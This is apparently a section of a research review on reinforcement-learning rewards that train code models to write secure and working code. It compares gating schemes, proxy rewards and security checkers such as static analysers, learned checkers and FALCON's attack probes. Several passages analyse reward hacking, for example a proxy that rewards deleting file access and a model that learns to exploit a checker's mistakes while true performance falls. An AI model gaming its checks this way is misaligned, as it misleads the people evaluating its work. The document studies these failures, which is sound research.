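A trainer can also apply a strict gate when choosing training examples. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-4B on solutions by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, keeping only those that passed both functional and security tests. Because a stronger model supplies the successful solutions, the student doesn't have to find them itself. On SusVibes, its functional pass rate rose from 12.90% to 27.96% and its joint pass rate from 2.10% to 5.91%. That is 28 more tasks with working solutions, and about seven more with solutions that were both working and secure.

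A model may not learn security from an example that passes both tests. In one SecureVibe experiment, fine-tuning only on secure solutions raised the functional pass rate on PatchEval-Gen from 58.33% to 62.00% but lowered the joint pass rate from 13.33% to 9.33%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent copying how the solutions implemented the feature without learning to recognise the security risk. On AutoBaxBench, however, the same training raised the joint pass rate from 18.49% to 27.94%.

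No published study appears to have compared a unit-test gate with a weighted sum for security while keeping the rest of training the same. The closest comparisons come from mathematics. In Li and colleagues' experiment, giving a bonus for brevity only to correct answers more than doubled the share of problems solved. *From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) reports a much smaller effect for a reward that scores the model's problem-solving strategy. Removing the correctness gate lowered average accuracy by about 1%, with the largest effect on the hardest problems. The ungated model peaked after the second pass through the data and had declined by the end of the third, while the gated model avoided the decline. A gate seems to matter more when the other reward is easier to earn without being right, which is a reason to expect a sizeable benefit in security, though the shortage of successes could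 cancel it.

### Resemblance in place of unit tests

All the gates that check behaviour need unit tests, which many security prompts lack. Wu and colleagues trained SecCoderX without any. They had a language model write 24,000 programming tasks likely to lead to vulnerabilities, and recorded SecCoderX's most likely answer to each before training. During GRPO training, SecCoderX wrote ten new answers per task, and a program kept its security reward only if it resembled the recorded answer. This resemblance serves as a functionality proxy in place of unit tests. The idea is that most security fixes are small additions, so a fixed program should look like the original with a few extra lines.

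The reward is

r = m + v + l + v·l·(1 + a)

and its parts are:

- m, for format, is 1 if the answer puts its code in a code block.
- v, for vulnerability, is 2 if a trained security checker finds the code secure and 0 otherwise.
- l, for length, is 1 if the number of lines is between 30% below and 50% above the original. It is −0.5 if the program is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 if it is shorter or longer than that.
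- a, between 0 and 1, is the similarity of the two programs' syntax trees, which represent how statements nest inside one another. It ignores the names of variables.

The last term of the sum, v·l·(1 + a), acts as the gate. It is zero for vulnerable code, positive for secure code of acceptable length, and negative for secure code that is too short or too long. These are the rewards for some possible answers, all in the right format:

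| Answer | v | l | a | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, acceptable length, similar structure | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Secure, acceptable length, unrelated structure | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| The original vulnerable answer, unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Vulnerable, 80% longer | 0 | −2 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Secure, 80% longer | 2 | −2 | 0.3 | −4.2 |

The formula correctly penalizes the empty answer, which earns 5 points less than the unchanged vulnerable one. But it gives an even lower reward to a secure rewrite that is 80% longer than the original. Making an overlong program secure lowers its reward from −1 to −4.2, and greater similarity to the original lowers it further, because *a* multiplies a negative number. At a similarity of 0.8, the same rewrite would earn −6.2. These results follow from the formula, and Wu and colleagues do not report observing such problems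 in training.

The guarded version of `read_note` is such a rewrite. Counting the import and the line that sets `BASE`, the open program has five lines of code and the guarded one has nine, so the guarded one is 80% longer and earns −3 at best. An empty version that kept those first two lines would have four lines, only 20% fewer than the open program, so it would earn at least 6. On this task the proxy would teach the model to delete the file access. This is less likely with longer programs, because the same four-line guard stays within the limit if the original has at least eight lines, and an empty function is easier to detect by its length. Wu and colleagues dropped tasks whose recorded answer had fewer than five lines, so `read_note` would barely pass their filter.

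For secure code, this reward depends mostly on length. An answer of acceptable length earns at least 6 of a possible 8 points whatever the code does, and similarity to the original answer adds at most 2. The proxy also doesn't measure whether the original answer worked, so it rewards preserving a bug as much as preserving a feature.

### What SecCoderX gained

These are the averages over CyberSecEval and CWEval, before and after training.

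| Model | Safety | Functionality | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 43.99% → 48.97% | 39.39% → 41.76% | 19.96% → 21.94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.58% → 55.36% | 52.36% → 50.99% | 28.44% → 31.91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.57% → 54.03% | 57.25% → 56.31% | 32.45% → 35.82% |

All three models became safer with little change in functionality, and their ESR rose by a modest 2.0 to 3.5 points. ProSec and SafeCoder lowered the ESR of the same models.

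However, the functionality results differed between the two benchmarks. On CyberSecEval, where a language model graded functionality, it rose by more than 2 points for two models and barely changed for the third. On CWEval, which uses unit tests, it fell from 59.12% to 56.53% for the 3B model and from 60.17% to 56.09% for the larger Qwen model. CodeLlama's functionality rose by 2.4 points on CWEval, but its ESR fell from 18.96% to 18.07%.

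On CWEval, the average functionality of the secure programs (ESR divided by safety) fell for all three models: from 81% to 74% for CodeLlama, from 93% to 82% for the 3B model, and from 98% to 89% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote six more secure programs than before on the 119 tasks, but its ESR rose by the equivalent of only 1.7 fully working programs. So some of SecCoderX's security gain on CWEval also came with broken code, though far less than with the earlier methods.

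On the general programming benchmarks HumanEval+ and MBPP+, pass@1 rose for every model, even though training used no unit tests. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 79.88% to 82.74% on HumanEval+. This may be because the reward compares each answer with the model's single most likely one, while the evaluators sampled answers at random. Training that pulls random answers towards the most likely one could raise pass@1 without adding any skill. It would also make repeated attempts more alike, which could lower pass@10, and pass@10 did fall in three of the six cases.

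### Which parts of the reward mattered

Wu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with one part of the reward removed at a time. Functionality is an average over all programs, while ESR counts only the secure ones, so the last column, functionality minus ESR, is the part of the functionality score that came from vulnerable programs.

| Reward | Safety | Functionality | ESR | Functionality from vulnerable programs |
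|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.57% | 57.25% | 32.45% | 24.80 points |
| Full reward | 54.03% | 56.31% | 35.82% | 20.49 points |
| No vulnerability term | 48.08% | 59.69% | 33.21% | 26.48 points |
| No length term | 48.30% | 57.13% | 33.52% | 23.61 points |
| No syntax-tree term | 56.00% | 50.76% | 36.36% | 14.40 points |
| No format term | 55.42% | 54.64% | 36.43% | 18.21 points |

Wu and colleagues call the syntax-tree term "a critical anchor" for functionality because functionality fell by 5.55 points without it. But ESR rose by 0.54 points. The last column shows that, without the term, the share of programs that worked but were vulnerable fell by 6.09 points, while the share that were both working and secure rose by 0.54. The term therefore helps users who would accept vulnerable code or repair it themselves, but there is no sign that it produces more code that is both working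 and secure.

The rise of 0.54 points is too small to show that the term does harm. Removing the format term, which Wu and colleagues consider only a safeguard, raised ESR by 0.61 points, so differences of this size may be noise.

Without the length term, safety fell almost to the untrained level and functionality rose slightly. This was the more surprising result, because one stated purpose of the term is to stop the model from writing empty code. Without it, an empty program would earn more than a working vulnerable one, so one would expect safety to rise and functionality to collapse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the limit on length keeps the model searching for small repairs close to its original answer, and that the search becomes too broad without it. If so, the term helped by directing the model towards fixes it could find, and deletion was a smaller danger in this training than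 the formula implies. None of the four runs tests the gate by itself, which would mean keeping every term but adding the security and resemblance rewards instead of multiplying them.

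## Ordering training stages, mixing data and rewarding single tokens

A trainer can also protect functional correctness without changing the reward formula. Correctness depends a lot on what the model learns first and how much ordinary programming it practises alongside security. Because a security fix often changes only a few tokens, the trainer can also focus training on those tokens instead of the whole program.

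### What a later stage can undo

Most recipes start with supervised fine-tuning on good examples, then use reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning makes the model write good programs more often, so reinforcement learning has more of them to reinforce.

The risk is that each stage improves only what it measures. If a model learns the guard in `read_note` during fine-tuning and then trains on unit tests alone, nothing in the second stage rewards the guard, because the program passes the same tests without it. A model can lose a lot of security this way, as in Yao and colleagues' tests-only runs, which nearly eliminated secure database queries. In the reverse order, a security-only stage can teach a model that already writes working code to delete code.

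A KL penalty slows both kinds of loss, but it protects only what the reference model can do. If the reference is the fine-tuned model, the penalty preserves any damage from fine-tuning along with the skills. It also compares the trained model with the reference only on the prompts in the current stage. If those prompts are all security tasks, the model's ordinary programming can drift without direct penalty.

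He and colleagues tested how much the strength of the KL penalty, which keeps a model near its earlier behaviour, matters when SVEN's method is used to add security training to two instruction-tuned models. Across eight KL weights from 0.2 to 25.6, models that wrote more secure code tended to write less correct code, and no weight gave both the highest security and the highest correctness.

### PurpCode's two stages

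*PurpCode* describes a recipe that trains for security and correctness in each of its two stages but mostly scores them on different tasks. In the first stage, called rule learning, the model answers each prompt eight times with the relevant security rules in its context. The developers keep one answer that passes the checks and fine-tune the model on it, replacing the detailed rules with a short reminder so that the model learns to recall them itself. For instance, when asked to load a YAML file, the model should first note the danger of unchecked input and then choose `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`.

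The second stage uses GRPO on about 143,000 prompts. About 78,000 are security tasks, scored by the static analyser CodeGuru, and 46,000 are ordinary programming tasks with unit tests. The rest cover malicious requests and questions about security. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so this design needs no weight between the security and functional rewards. The number of prompts of each kind influences the balance between them, much as a weight would.

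The drawback is that the reward for security tasks checks only that the answer contains code, not that the code works, so functional correctness there depends on habits carried over from the ordinary tasks. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Stage | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | CodeLMSec, secure | CWEval Python, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.9% | 68.5% | 39.6% | 48.0% |
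| After rule learning | 81.1% | 64.0% | 54.7% | 52.0% |
| After GRPO | 82.4% | 66.4% | 98.4% | 52.0% |

The recipe did little harm to ordinary programming. Rule learning lowered the MBPP+ score by 4.5 points, and GRPO recovered about half of that loss. The gain was tiny on CWEval, the only benchmark in the table that tests correctness on security tasks. The percentages are consistent with 25 tasks, so the joint score rose from 12 tasks to 13, with no further gain from GRPO. The improvement appears far larger on CodeLMSec, which has no functional tests.

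Refusals don't explain the difference. On a separate set of 589 harmless requests, the final model answered 97.3% with code that CodeGuru accepted, though nobody ran that code to see if it worked.

The method of sampling prompts in the second stage mattered about as much as the stages themselves. PurpCode adjusts how many prompts it draws so that enough of them are useful to GRPO. A prompt is useful when the model's answers to it earn different rewards. With an earlier sampling method that discards surplus useful prompts, the final model scored 78.7% on HumanEval+ and 65.1% on MBPP+, both below the untrained model, and 48.0% on CWEval, level with it.

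### No clean test of order

No published study appears to have trained the same model on the same correctness and security data in both orders. PurpCode's developers tried skipping rule learning only in a preliminary experiment, which they report failed because the untrained model could not produce the safety reasoning they wanted to reinforce. This supports starting with rule learning, but it doesn't settle whether correctness or security should come first, since each of their stages includes both.

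Two comparisons between adding security training later and mixing it in from the start gave opposite results. In tests by He and colleagues, SafeCoder, which mixes security examples into instruction tuning, did better on security and correctness together than SVEN's later stage with the same data. Xu and colleagues got better results with CodeLlama-7B when they added SafeCoder's data in a later preference-training stage. With that approach, 40.3% of the model's code was vulnerable and it scored 27.8% on a multilingual version of HumanEval, compared with 42.9% and 19.8% when the data was included in instruction tuning.

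Both comparisons change more than the timing. SVEN and SafeCoder use different training losses, and so do the two CodeLlama runs, which also started from models with different instruction tuning.

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on order, which arranged security tasks by difficulty. Models were trained first to detect vulnerabilities, then to repair them, and finally to write secure code. With this order, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 69.5% on HumanEval Pro, a general benchmark that requires the model to reuse its own functions. Disrupting the order lowered the score to 66.6%, but shuffling the tasks at random gave 69.1%. Both changes lowered security on CodeLMSec by about 3 points. The experiment did not test correctness on security tasks.

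### Mixing ordinary tasks into security training

SafeCoder draws each training example at random from a set that combines ordinary examples with pairs of secure and vulnerable code. The model learns to reproduce the answer in an ordinary example, and to make the secure version more likely and the vulnerable version less likely in a security pair. If a security update makes the model worse at ordinary coding, the ordinary examples that follow can correct this. SafeCoder uses 5 or 12 times as much ordinary data as security data, depending on the model.

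They found that adding the security data to instruction tuning lowered pass@1 on HumanEval by 0.9 to 2.7 points across six models. Their three ablations separately removed part of the security data, the focus on changed tokens, and the penalty on vulnerable code. None removed the ordinary data, so their comparison with SVEN comes closest to measuring what the mixture contributes.

He and colleagues measured correctness only on general benchmarks. On the security tasks, they discarded programs that did not parse or compile and ran CodeQL on the rest. The later retests that found heavy functional losses used security-sensitive tasks. The mixture probably protects these tasks least, because nearly all of the training signal on such prompts comes from the security pairs.

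ProSec mixes its security pairs with ordinary pairs, which teach the model not to add security code where it doesn't belong, such as a sanitising step in a program that only prints text. To find the ordinary answers that most needed protection, Xu and colleagues first trained a model on the security pairs alone and saved it every 100 steps. They gave an ordinary answer priority in the final mixture if it became less likely as the related security fix became more likely.

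With 30% of the available ordinary pairs, this selection left 27.5% of the code vulnerable, compared with 32.8% for a random selection, and the general programming scores were nearly the same. Correctness depended more on the number of pairs than on how they were selected. The general score collapsed at 10% of the pairs, reached 42.1% at 30%, and gained only 3 more points at 70%. Xu and colleagues did not report a run without ordinary pairs, but they did add the pairs to SafeCoder's security data, which had none. This raised the general score from 43.4% to 46.1% and the share of vulnerable code slightly, from 33.1% to 34.4%.

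All of these correctness scores come from general benchmarks. The 10% setting also produced the least vulnerable code, but a model that fails most ordinary tasks may get that result by writing broken code. Checking this would require functional tests on the security tasks.

### Rewarding the tokens that make code secure

GRPO gives every token in a program the same advantage, so in the guarded `read_note`, the line that returns the file's contents gets as much credit as the guard. If the unguarded version scores badly, GRPO penalizes that same line even though the fault is the missing check. Some training methods for ordinary programming already use more local signals. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) lists methods that concentrate training on error-prone tokens, selected regions or single lines.

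Quan and colleagues apply the idea to security. Their Vul2Safe framework produces the training data by having DeepSeek-R1 repair real vulnerable code. SRCode, their training method, fine-tunes a model on detection and repair and then uses PPO with token-level rewards:

1. The model writes a program of L tokens.
2. A much larger teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, marks the tokens that implement a security measure. Each marked token earns 0.2.
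3. The teacher also looks for vulnerabilities anywhere in the program. If it finds any, it sets a penalty based on their number and severity, with an upper limit of 0.2, and every token loses an equal share.
4. Each token's total also includes a score from a separate reward model.
5. PPO turns the totals into advantages. A token's advantage depends on the rewards that come after it as well as its own, so the line that computes `path` can get credit for the guard that follows.

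The penalty applies to the whole program because vulnerabilities often come from missing code, such as an omitted check, which can't be traced to a single token.

With this scheme, a model gets no security bonus for deleting code. The empty program has no marked tokens and no vulnerability, so it gets 0 from the teacher, while the guarded program gets 2.4 if the teacher marks a dozen tokens. But an incomplete guard may score almost as high. Without `os.sep`, the check in `read_note` still lets an attacker into a neighbouring folder. If the limit of 0.2 applies to the penalty for the whole program, a single marked token is enough to cancel it. The formula also gives longer guards a larger reward. Quan and colleagues do not report seeing models exploit either weakness.

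No part of the reward comes from running unit tests. Quan and colleagues did, however, measure correctness on security tasks, using the joint pass rate on CWEval's C and C++ tasks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Reinforcement learning | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 32.7% |
| PPO | 26.9% | 30.8% |
| PPO with token-level rewards | 34.6% | 38.5% |

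Adding token-level rewards to PPO raised its score by 7.7 points, with or without the earlier fine-tuning. Ordinary PPO lowered the score slightly in both cases. The percentages are consistent with a test of 52 tasks, which would make the 7.7-point gain four tasks and the loss from ordinary PPO one. The full method also gained four tasks on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, but only one on the 3B Qwen model. Scores on two general benchmarks stayed level or rose by at most 3.6 points for all three models.

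One CWEval task shows how a security check can be secure but functionally incorrect. The program has to read an array index from text and return −1 if the index is invalid. Code from the model trained with ordinary PPO checked the index but shut down the program when the check failed. Code from the SRCode model used nearly the same check and returned −1. Quan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often the difference occurs.

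### Localized preference optimization

Preference training can also be local. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces localized preference optimization (LPO) and DiSCo, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of vulnerable and secure Python programs written by GPT-4o. Each pair includes an explanation of the vulnerability and the fix.

The model first learns, through supervised fine-tuning, to write the explanation and then the secure program. For the preference stage, a text-comparison tool finds the tokens that differ between the two programs in each pair. Let a⁺ be the total log-probability of the changed tokens in the secure program and L⁺ the program's length, with a⁻ and L⁻ the same for the vulnerable program. Let u be the total log-probability of all the other tokens in the secure answer, including the explanation. The model then minimises

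−log σ( β·(a⁺/L⁺ − a⁻/L⁻) − γ ) − λ·u

where σ is the logistic function, β = 10, γ = 5.4 and λ = 0.05. The first term pushes the model to favour the secure tokens over the vulnerable ones by a margin. The second keeps the rest of the program likely. Hasan and colleagues added it because models trained without it drifted towards code that did not parse, which an analyser can count as secure.

The method relies on pairs that differ only in security. If the empty `read_note` were marked as preferred over the open one, nearly every token would differ, and the model would learn to delete code. Hasan and colleagues checked the secure programs with static analysers and had GPT-4o revise them once. Two further revisions left fewer security problems in the data but made the code overcomplicated, and a model trained on it scored 2.4 points lower on HumanEvalX, a general benchmark.

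The table shows each model untrained, after fine-tuning, and after LPO. The first results column gives the share of insecure code on the SecurityEval benchmark, and the others give pass@1 on general benchmarks.

| Model | Insecure code | HumanEvalX | MBXP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2-2.7B | 56.0% → 29.3% → 20.9% | 47.0% → 50.5% → 51.3% | 42.8% → 57.5% → 57.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% → 31.1% → 15.6% | 30.4% → 36.5% → 37.2% | 36.1% → 44.3% → 40.8% |
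| Mistral-7B | 54.6% → 27.4% → 14.7% | 27.4% → 37.1% → 28.7% | 32.5% → 45.5% → 42.1% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% → 31.6% → 11.4% | 33.2% → 38.2% → 38.9% | 42.1% → 47.5% → 44.9% |

Hasan and colleagues conclude that their training improves coding ability, which is true relative to the untrained models, but almost all of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The later LPO stage undid part of it, lowering every model's MBXP score and erasing most of Mistral's gain on HumanEvalX.

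They also removed parts of the method one at a time on StarCoder2:

| Training | Insecure code | HumanEvalX |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| No focus on changed tokens | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| No term for the other tokens | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| No explanations | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| No earlier fine-tuning | 12.1% | 35.5% |

In LPO, focusing on the changed tokens made the code much more secure but hardly affected correctness. (Removing this focus also removes the term for the other tokens, since no tokens are left outside it.) SafeCoder uses a similar focus, and removing it lowered security by 12.2 points on StarCoder-1B and 10.6 on Phi-2, while HumanEval scores rose by a point or less. These general benchmarks therefore give little support to the usual argument for localized training, that it spares code that was already fine. Correctness in LPO was protected by the term for the other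 tokens, the explanations and, to a lesser extent, the earlier fine-tuning.

Hasan and colleagues ran no functional tests on their security tasks. They inspected errors by hand and found that the trained models sometimes added unnecessary error handling and wrapper functions, which a general benchmark may not detect. Quan and colleagues included a DiSCo baseline in their CWEval tests, and its joint pass rate was 4 to 6 points below the untrained model's in all three cases. However, those tests were in C and C++, and DiSCo contains only Python.

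## How errors in the security checker shift the balance

The rewards described so far treat the security checker's verdict as correct, but checkers make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a vulnerable program that the checker accepts, and a false alarm is a secure program that it flags. Misses allow a model to keep writing vulnerable code that works. False alarms can teach it to break working code without making it any more secure. (Papers often call these false negatives and false positives, but some use "false positive" for a bad answer that gets a reward, which in this case would be a miss.)

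### What each mistake rewards

Suppose a static analyser accepts `os.path.basename` as protection against path traversal but doesn't recognise the `realpath` comparison in the guarded `read_note`. `basename` keeps only the last part of a path, so it turns `../../etc/passwd` into a harmless `passwd`. But it also turns `2026/march.txt` into `march.txt`, so a program that uses it passes only two of the three unit tests.

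In a weighted sum with α at 0.5, the false alarm lowers the guarded program's reward to 0.5, while the `basename` program earns 0.83. If a GRPO group contains these two along with the open and empty programs, the `basename` program gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three each get −0.58. Training would teach the model to stop supporting subfolders. The `basename` program earns more than the guarded one at any α above 0.25.

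Suppose the analyser accepts any `startswith` check, even one that omits `os.sep` and so exposes neighbouring folders such as `/srv/notes-private`. A program with this faulty check passes all three tests and earns the full reward. Functional correctness doesn't suffer, but the reward doesn't train the model to add the missing separator.

Multiplying the rewards doesn't prevent either problem. Under the graded product, the guarded program that the checker wrongly flags earns 0 and the `basename` program earns 0.67, while the program with the faulty guard still earns 1.

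Random mistakes work differently. If the checker's errors don't depend on how a program is written, a secure program gets an average security reward of 1 minus the false-alarm rate, and a vulnerable one gets the miss rate. The difference between them is

signal = 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate

If a security checker misses 30% of vulnerable programs and flags 20% of secure ones, secure programs pass only 50 percentage points more often than vulnerable ones (80% versus 30%). Writing secure code then earns, on average, half the extra reward the trainer intended, which shifts the balance towards the unit tests. Random false alarms don't encourage over-defensive code, because they affect over-defensive programs as often as any others.

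*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes GRPO training on mathematics with a checker that randomly accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones. Correcting for these known error rates gave results close to those from error-free rewards. One correction subtracts the rate of wrongly accepted answers from each reward, then divides the result by one minus the sum of the two error rates. In a weighted sum of security and correctness rewards, the same division would restore the security reward's intended weight.

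Security checkers' mistakes are systematic rather than random. A static analyser makes the same mistake every time it analyses the same pattern, so a model can learn to produce that pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including code it accepts by mistake.

### How accurate the checkers are

Popular static analysers disagree widely about whether the same code is secure. Dai and colleagues ran three of them on 1,140 programs that Qwen2.5-Coder had written for BigCodeBench after SafeCoder training. CodeQL rated 98.8% of the programs secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. Bearer's most common finding, reported 200 times, was a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm (CWE-327).

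A checker that accepts nearly everything also gives GRPO very little to learn from about security. If CodeQL's 14 flagged programs are typical and spread evenly over the tasks, about 91% of groups of eight would contain no flagged program. Every program in those groups would get the same security reward, so the reward would cancel out when GRPO compares them.

Dai and colleagues checked which verdicts were right by inspecting a small sample of programs that Mistral-7B had written with SVEN. They give the sample size as 44, but their results add up to 42 programs, half of them vulnerable. They also tested two language models as checkers. The last column shows the result of the signal formula.

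| Checker | Vulnerable programs missed | Secure programs flagged | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 19 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 0.10 |
| Bearer | 12 of 21 | 6 of 21 | 0.14 |
| Bandit | 18 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 0 |

The analysers missed most of the vulnerabilities, and the language models flagged almost everything. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B reported that a program leaked sensitive information through its logs, although the program did no logging. The sample is too small to rank the five checkers, but none was very good at telling secure programs from vulnerable ones.

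People can also disagree about what counts as vulnerable. Dai and colleagues give an example of a vulnerability that CodeQL missed. The task was to write a function that runs a backup script supplied by the caller, and the generated program runs the script without checking it for malicious commands. They classify this as command injection, but the task requires running the script. A checker that flagged every such program would reward the model for refusing to do the task.

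Le and colleagues measured the accuracy of language-model judges on a larger scale while developing FALCON, their system for attacking generated code. They used programs that three GPT-5 models had written for CWEval, whose test inputs come with known security labels. Some judges read the source code, while others read a trace, a record of what the program did when it ran.

| Checker | Misses | False alarms | Signal |
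|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 66.4% | 18.0% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2, reading code | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading code | 26.9% | 37.3% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2, reading traces | 0.2% | 23.9% | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading traces | 29.0% | 3.5% | 0.67 |
| FALCON's fixed rules, reading traces | 2.6% | 2.3% | 0.95 |

The pattern is similar to that in the small sample. CodeQL mostly misses vulnerabilities, and language models that read source code raise many false alarms. Both judges did much better with traces, probably because they only had to interpret one observed run instead of predicting what the code might do.

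FALCON's own figures measure how well it interprets a given attack, so they exclude vulnerabilities that it fails to attack. In a separate test on programs by GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.4 also as the attacker, the share of tasks with a successful attack rose from 20.2% with one attempt to 40.3% with 10 to 20. With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as the attacker, the share never exceeded 16.8%. A weak attacker can therefore miss many vulnerabilities even if the rules for judging its attacks are nearly perfect.

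### Which mistake to avoid

REAL tries to avoid missing vulnerabilities, even at the risk of more false alarms, while FALCON makes the opposite choice. REAL's analyser recognises safeguards conservatively, so it may flag a program whose safeguard is real but unfamiliar. Yao and colleagues argue that this guides the model towards code that is easier to reason about. It seems to do little harm on database tasks, since placeholders satisfy both the analyser and the unit tests. It would do more harm on a task like `read_note` if the only guard the analyser recognised broke a feature.

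Le and colleagues designed FALCON's training reward to avoid false alarms, because repeatedly penalising correct code could push the model towards "over-defensive, less functional solutions". FALCON withholds the security reward only when it observes a violation in a running program:

1. An attacker model writes short scripts, called probes, that call the generated code with hostile input. For `read_note`, a probe could put a file containing a unique marker outside `/srv/notes` and request it through a path with `..`.
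2. An automatic check discards misleading probes, such as those that replace the function they are supposed to test or read the secret file themselves. On SusVibes, it discarded 11.4% of 24,515 probes.
3. FALCON runs the remaining probes in a sandbox and records a trace of each run.
4. Fixed rules search the trace for crashes and for signs of a successful attack, such as the marker appearing in the function's output. The rules for successful attacks cover 33 CWE types.

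If the rules find no violation, the program gets the full security reward, even if the result was unclear or no valid probe reached the code. The empty `read_note` therefore gets the full reward, as does a program too broken for any probe to call. Only the functional reward discourages the model from writing such programs.

Le and colleagues also tested FALCON as a source of feedback for repairing code without training. GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for CWEval and revised them over five rounds, using feedback from one of four checkers. The next table compares the improvement measured by each checker with the change in the joint pass rate on CWEval's own tests, which the model and the checkers had no access to.

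| Source of feedback | Reported security gain | Joint pass rate gain |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Language-model judge, reading code | 16.0 points | 0 points |
| Tests written by an attacker model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The attacker model in the last row had to specify the correct output for each test, so a wrong guess could cause a false alarm.

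These results support avoiding false alarms, at least in repair. CodeQL missed most vulnerabilities in the accuracy test, but the small improvement it reported matched the improvement on the hidden tests. The judge reported a larger improvement, but its feedback made no difference overall. The effect varied by language, with the joint pass rate rising from 64% to 88% in Python but falling from 67% to 48% in C++.

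The results don't settle how checker errors affect training. Unlike a weighted sum, the repair loop had no unit tests to stop the model from breaking code in response to a false alarm. Le and colleagues also report only joint scores for the judge, so its failures in C++ could have come from broken code or remaining vulnerabilities.

### Using a learned checker as a reward

FALCON's training experiment also includes a reward from a learned checker. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained this checker in *SecCodePRM* to score code piece by piece as a model writes it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, with labels from static analysers and human experts. They counted the pieces of the original function that the repair changed as vulnerable, and everything in the repaired version as secure.

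SecCodePRM's accuracy varies greatly between datasets. It classified 96.8% of functions correctly on PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ code, but only 72% on part of SVEN's data. On PreciseBugs, which contains much longer programs, it found 67% of the vulnerable examples, and 47% of its alarms were false.

A learned checker can also rely on features unrelated to security. In BigVul, another dataset that Yu, Mangal and colleagues considered, vulnerable functions averaged 720 tokens and secure ones 256, so a checker could do well by flagging long functions. They therefore left this data out of the training set. Otherwise, a model trained on the checker's output could have earned a higher reward by writing less code.

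SecCodePRM was tested as a way to choose between finished answers and was suggested as a possible training reward. When it picked the best of 20 programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for each CWEval task, the functional pass rate was 59.7% and the joint pass rate was 42.9%. Ranking the programs by Qwen's own probabilities gave 56.8% and 32.7%. A general-purpose scorer with no security training reached a joint pass rate of 38.7%, so more than half of the improvement in that rate may have come from choosing better code in general.

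Reinforcement learning can exploit a checker's mistakes more than choosing between 20 answers can. Selection can only pick a program that exploits a mistake if one is already among the 20, but reinforcement learning can make such programs more common with every update.

### Six security rewards compared

Le and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In every run, half the reward came from the share of unit tests passed and half from security. For the security half, they compared REAL's analyser, SecCodePRM, FALCON, and the average of each pair, with three random seeds for each setting. They used REAL's version of SecCodePLT+ as data and held out its 164 test tasks from training.

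For FALCON, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote a set of probes for each training task after reading the untrained model's solutions. To save time, the trainers reused the same probes throughout training. The probes therefore targeted the untrained model's mistakes and could have missed ones that appeared later.

The held-out evaluation used the dataset's own unit tests and security tests, which had no part in any of the rewards. These are the joint pass rates:

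| Security reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's analyser | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| REAL's analyser + SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON + REAL's analyser | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| FALCON + SecCodePRM | 51.95% | 77.26% |

Every model steadily increased its own training reward, so the training curves would not have revealed the differences in this table. With the 3B model, the rewards from REAL's analyser and from SecCodePRM kept rising after the held-out joint pass rate had begun to fall, as one would expect if the model was learning to exploit the checker's mistakes.

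Averaging the analyser and SecCodePRM did not help. Averaging leaves each checker with only a quarter of the total reward, so avoiding a false alarm from one of them earns at most as much as passing half the unit tests, instead of nearly all of them. If one checker's large share of the reward had been the main problem, averaging any two checkers should have improved the results. These two may have shared too many mistakes, since both check code without running it.

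Adding FALCON to either checker helped, and both combinations beat FALCON alone. A plausible explanation is that FALCON's observed violations correct some of the other checker's mistakes, while the other checker covers vulnerabilities that no probe triggers. If so, a trainer doesn't have to choose between avoiding misses and avoiding false alarms. It is less clear which checker to combine with FALCON, because REAL's analyser worked better at 3B and SecCodePRM worked better at 7B.

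Le and colleagues tested their own signal with an evaluation that may favour it. The held-out security tests run the program with hostile input, much as FALCON's probes do. A model trained with FALCON could therefore have learned to withstand the kind of attack used in the tests, while leaving vulnerabilities that only an analyser would find. Adding an unrelated static analyser to the evaluation would help to check this.

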